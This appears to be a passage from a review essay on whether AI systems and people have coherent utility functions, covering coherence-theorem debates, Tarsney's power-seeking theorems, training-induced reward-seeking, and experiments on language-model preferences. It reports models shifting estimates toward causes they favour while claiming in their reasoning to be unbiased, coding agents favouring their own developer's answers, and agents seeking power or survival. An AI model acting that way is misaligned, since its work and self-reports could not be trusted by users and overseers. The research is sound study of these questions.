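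Shah replied that he had been arguing against a different step. He had denied that intelligence alone shows that a system cares about anything, whereas Grace starts with an agent that already cares about something, if only weakly and inconsistently. He accepted that such an agent might develop stronger goals, though he too didn't know how strong the effect was. He doubted it was accurate to say that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about things.

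Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had a deeper worry that Grace needs preferences to exist inside the agent, separately from its behaviour, but describes a preference as a tendency to act in favour of certain outcomes. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. Health points are related to real health, and a points system might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but it would be a bad guide to designing an artificial liver.

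Grace's example of the couples still holds, because we can ask the people in the car what they want. For an AI, her argument is only as strong as our evidence that something inside it plays the role that wants play in people. She gives Miles a reason, which the theorems don't, to expect that an AI with muddled goals will develop clearer ones, but no reason to expect that a system without goals will develop any.

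### Power, and preferences about actions

Much of the concern about goal-directed AI is that almost any goal seems to give an agent a reason to seek power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much of this can be proved about an agent whose goals are unknown. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility over final outcomes and that its utility function is drawn at random. The probability distribution favours no outcome, rules out no utility function, and gives zero probability to the agent valuing all outcomes equally.

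Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries, or gambles, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If that position also lets the agent shift the probabilities a little further in *every* direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Survival fits this pattern, at least roughly, because a destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, and a surviving agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing.

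Most real choices involve trade-offs, which can make the ranking fail. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Position X lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Position Y lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

| Agent | Expected utility of X | Expected utility of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 11/12 | X |
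| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 1/9 | 1/4 | Y |

Nobody can say which position a random agent will probably choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power avoids this problem. An agent has near-absolute power if it could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. The results are more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining such power than in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky.

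These theorems assume a maximiser that cares about final outcomes, so they don't answer Shah's objection. Tarsney doubts that coherence arguments can justify this assumption. An agent might also have preferences about its own actions, including an aversion to seeking power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it, so agents might still tend to seek power overall.

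Designers aren't in that state of ignorance, though, and they could try to build in the aversion. An essay from May 2026 gives the example of a trading program whose only goal is profit. A second agent gets a utility of 1 for copying the program whenever the program's choice would be legal, 1 for making no trade whenever that choice would be illegal, and 0 for anything else. This is Shah's construction with a useful policy in place of the twitching. The second agent maximises its utility function perfectly, and no amount of profit would lead it to break the law.

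A utility maximiser can be useful and still obey firm rules, but training one to do both may be expensive. Developers can measure profits daily, but courts take far longer to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers might also have to train the profit-seeking program first and then a law-abiding copy. This could double the work, and it would offer no protection if the original were already too dangerous to run. The theorems don't cover these practical questions about cost and competition.

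### Training as a source of goals

A more recent critic of Shah's post argued that it overlooks how AI systems are made. Reinforcement learning usually rewards results, so it would weed out an agent that ran in circles, even if the agent's utility function rated circling highly. Another commenter replied that this is a good argument, but that it supplies the premise Shah said was missing. If so, the reason to expect an AI to pursue outcomes is its training rather than the consistency of its preferences.

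Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents both routes. Competition may select against agents that others can exploit, and reinforcement learning trains agents on an explicit numerical objective. Levine defines utility over trajectories (complete histories), so Shah's twitching robot still counts as a utility maximiser.

Levine also describes a different tradition, from neuroscience, which treats an agent as an active predictor whose goal is a probability distribution g over what it would like to observe. An animal that strongly "expects" a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and acts to get warm. The two approaches partly agree, because adding up log g(x) over the agent's observations x gives an ordinary utility function. If g gives warmth a probability of 0.99 and cold 0.01, each warm moment scores about −0.01 and each cold one about −4.6.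 But the active predictor also values information for its own sake.

This version is less permissive than Shah's because it scores observations instead of actions, so a twitch that the robot can't sense doesn't affect the score. But it still takes the goal as given. A better test of whether a system has a goal may be whether it keeps succeeding when its surroundings change. Another of Levine's examples, a thermostat that someone has wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, fails this test. When the room gets cold, the thermostat calls for more "heat" and makes the room colder. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would be goal-directed in a much stronger sense. Even then, behaviour alone may not reveal the goal, because different combinations of goals and beliefs can produce the same actions.

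Knowing the training objective doesn't settle the matter either. Levine notes that agents often don't adopt their reward as their own goal, especially in situations unlike their training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

A simple experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows why such measurements are needed. The researchers rewarded a small simulated agent only for the quality of its actions, but made an unrelated trait correlate with quality. The trait became more common during training, and became rarer when they made the correlation negative. A disposition can therefore spread just because it correlates with success, and reading the reward function wouldn't reveal that it would.

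Training might spread a general habit of working out what will earn reward and doing that. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when this habit would beat behaviours that earn reward without considering it. In the model, more varied training favours reward-seeking, and enough variety lets it win even when it starts out very rare. This makes sense because a trick that works in one task is often useless in the next, while working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them. If real systems behave like the model, varied training would produce the goal-directedness that Shah said the theorems couldn't establish, but the goal would be reward itself rather than what the designers were trying to reward.

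## Whether the choices of people and AI models fit a utility function

Miles accepts that people are inconsistent and expects an effective AI to be less so. Experiments only partly support this. People seldom have circular preferences like the traveller's, though they depart from expected utility in other ways. Language models made to choose between two outcomes mostly follow a single ranking, and more capable models do so more closely. But the ranking poorly predicts how hard a model will work for the outcomes it ranks highest.

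### Telling a cycle from an error

People don't always choose the same way when they face the same choice twice, so one circular set of answers is weak evidence that their preferences are circular. Suppose someone picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If they also pick C over A 60% of the time, their usual choices form a cycle. If they instead pick A over C 70% of the time, their usual choices follow the ranking A, B, C, and the exceptions are noise.

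Asking each question only once hardly separates the two cases. If the answers are independent, the first person gives circular answers in 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28% of rounds, and the second in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 22%. Someone answering by coin toss would do so in 25%. Researchers therefore repeat questions to see how often people contradict themselves, and work out how many cycles those slips would produce on their own. Even this can mislead, because someone whose ranking changes from day to day can show a cycle on average while being consistent each day, just as Bales's company board can have circular preferences when none of its members does.

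### Circular choices in people

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2013), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, set out to provoke cycles. Earlier experiments had given everyone the same gambles, which might tempt only a few people into a cycle. Baillon and colleagues instead fitted the gambles to each of their 54 students. They first found a series of money amounts that were equally far apart in value to that student, and then built 14 sets of three gambles from them. With rounded averages, one set looks like this, where a single draw with three equally likely results settles all the gambles:

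| Gamble | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €75 | €75 | €45 |
| B | €45 | €90 | €60 |
| C | €60 | €60 | €75 |

An expected utility maximiser would be indifferent between the three, but regret theory predicts that people's preferences will form a cycle. It assumes that people compare what they got with what the other option would have given them, and that missing out on €30 hurts more than twice as much as missing out on €15. Someone who chooses B over A might miss out on €30 (result 1), while someone who chooses A over B would miss out on at most €15, so A looks better. For the same reason, B looks better than C (result 2) and C better than A (result 3).

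On average, only about 10% of the students' answers to a set were circular, and the cycle that regret theory predicts was rarer than its reverse. Slips could explain all of these cycles. When the researchers repeated some of the questions, the students gave the same answer 73% of the time. If everyone had a true ranking and was equally likely to slip on every question, that much inconsistency would produce cycles about 13.5% of the time. Baillon and colleagues used a more careful error model and also could not reject the hypothesis that nobody had circular preferences. For each of ten students, measured attitudes to regret clearly predicted a cycle in all 14 sets. None of them showed more than three, although those with the strongest attitudes did cycle more often.

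Baillon and colleagues cite two other experiments that did find cycles, by Loomes and co-authors in 1991 and by Starmer and Sugden in 1998. About 20% of the answers were circular, and the predicted cycle was the more common one. That imbalance is some evidence for regret, but not proof, because mistakes can also favour one direction if most people share a ranking or find some questions harder than others. Real cycles may well exist in a minority of people, but they are too rare to be the main way people are inconsistent.

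A better-established departure from expected utility is that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Several earlier experiments had found this pattern, and Baillon and colleagues found it again. By their estimate, people treat a 10% chance of the better prize as about 19%, and a 90% chance as about 67%. In prospect theory, the leading descriptive theory of choice under risk, people weight probabilities this way and judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, so the same sum can feel good or bad depending on what they compare it with. People also tend to give an event more weight when the experimenter describes it as two separate events.

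Distorting probabilities violates independence, but it doesn't produce cycles. A person who follows prospect theory still ranks all gambles in one order, as long as the reference point and the description of the gambles stay fixed. People therefore come closer to meeting the video's two conditions than to meeting von Neumann and Morgenstern's four.

### Forced choices in language models

The best-known evidence that AI models have utility functions comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally asked about each pair ten times in each order and recorded the percentage of times a model chose each outcome.

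They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, and treats each answer as a comparison between one random draw from each curve. If two curves have averages one unit apart and each has a variance of one half, the AI model should pick the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time. The researchers tested the fitted function on comparisons they had held back, because with so many averages and variances to adjust, a close fit to the answers used for fitting would prove little. Its accuracy on the held-back comparisons rose steadily with the size of the AI model.

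Circular preferences became rarer as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples were circular, against 25% for a model that answered at random. The researchers also offered lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility a model gave the lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in larger models, both when the question stated the probabilities and when it left them out, as with an election that several candidates might win. These results are evidence that larger models' preferences come closer to fitting expected utility, which a ranking of guaranteed outcomes could not show.

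More capable models were not more consistent in every way. Their choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later fitted a hyperbolic discount curve more closely than less capable models' choices did. People's choices also fit this kind of curve. Someone who discounts the future this way may prefer the larger, later sum while both are far off, then switch to the smaller one when it is nearly due.

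The results for transitivity have held up in newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average. Many of their outcomes included the number of people or animals someone would save, which may have made some comparisons easy. But accuracy was 92.1% for political policies, which had no such numbers.

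The case for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treat the growing decisiveness of larger models as a sign of it, but a model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first. It took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. The researchers interpret "always pick A" as indifference, and their utility functions fit better when they count it that way, but a preferential gap would produce the same answers. They could have told the two apart by adding a few dollars to the $3,000, because an indifferent model would then take the money whichever option came first.

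In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models also answer "equal preference" or "depends". When the models compared values such as privacy and truthfulness in the abstract, they gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. This shows that much of the apparent completeness of their preferences comes from forcing a choice. It doesn't prove that the models have gaps in their preferences, because "depends" may only mean that the question was too vague.

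### Order, wording and context

A habit of picking the first option can also create cycles. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 (−1 would be a perfect downward trend). Leaving out the models with a strong habit of picking by position weakened the correlation only slightly, to −0.60. But for professional tasks, leaving out such models gave a correlation of −0.25, which with 13 models could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues reply that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair if the worry is that someone could exploit the model, but a habit of picking the first option is not evidence of what the model values.

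How much rewording a question changes a model's answers seems to depend on the strength of the preference and the format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions in long software logs, and the rankings of the two models they checked barely changed. However, their outcomes included matters of life and death, and weaker preferences seem to be less stable. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), a study of preferences among names, cities and numbers, some wordings made a model favour items with a certain feature and others made it favour items without it. Preferences among numbers were the most affected. When asked which item it would put first, the model mostly chose the first in alphabetical or numerical order, so it may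 have treated this as a question about sorting. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that rewording changed models' scores on a values questionnaire by about 9%, but their decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5%.

Context can change a choice even when the options stay the same. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether models would choose a premium product over an ordinary one. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practical use. Some of this is reasonable, because a premium product may be worth more as a treat. Models also chose the premium product 36% more often when the money came from a gift card instead of a bank account, which is harder to justify. People do something similar, so these models share a human inconsistency even though they also have consistent rankings.

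### Whether models act on their rankings

When a utility function predicts a model's held-back answers, we know that the model has a stable ranking of the options in the test, but not whether it will pursue the top-ranked outcomes in other situations, as a goal-directed agent would. Mazeika and colleagues took a first step towards testing this by letting models answer in their own words, for instance about which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But they were still only stating preferences and didn't have to do anything to get what they chose.

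A model's decisions often differ from what its answers would predict. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had models estimate the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, decide whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They used both to infer how bad each model treated each kind of mistake as being. For example, if missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is not an option, the model should diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above 10%. The models' decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with such trade-offs, and every model struggled to describe its own trade-off accurately. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) found a similar mismatch in economic games. The researchers inferred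 preferences from models' answers to questions, but these preferences mispredicted how the models played, even in the final round, when there were no later moves to plan for. These prediction errors were most consistent for the model's own payoff.

AI models' preferences predict the advice they give much better than they predict how well the models perform tasks. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured how five leading models ranked 72 entities, then had the models advise a user on which to donate to. The advice closely matched the rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less. The researchers then told the models that correct answers in a reading test would earn money for one of the entities. Two models did slightly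 better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. The gains were under one percentage point. The researchers found no effect on complex tasks that the models carried out as agents.

Zhou and Ackerman tested more directly whether models put more effort into outcomes they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome it ranked high and another for one it ranked low, and a panel of other models judged the pairs without knowing which was which. The entry for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Models wrote no better when told that winning would save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. The judges could detect effort, because entries won 76.8%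 of the time when the prompt urged the model to do its best.

This is strong evidence against treating these rankings as motives, though Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models of the time. They did find that the models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something plainly harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. The models may have learned in training to avoid helping with harm, without having any general drive to bring about the outcomes they rank highest.

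Other experiments have found that models' preferences affect their work even when nobody asks for them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate above a certain figure would send a donation to a good cause and a lower one would send it to a bad cause, or the other way round. Most models shifted their estimates in the direction that would fund the good cause. Claude models often revised an estimate until it did so, while insisting in their reasoning that they were being unbiased. Coding agents also tended to give higher marks to answers labelled as coming from their own developer's model, although all the answers came from the same model.

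A model's estimate or mark can shift towards the result it prefers without any extra work, whereas writing a better essay for the competition takes effort. But in one exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This conflicts with the null results for agents and essays. Models may work harder for an outcome when their task is to bring it about directly than when they have to win it as a prize.
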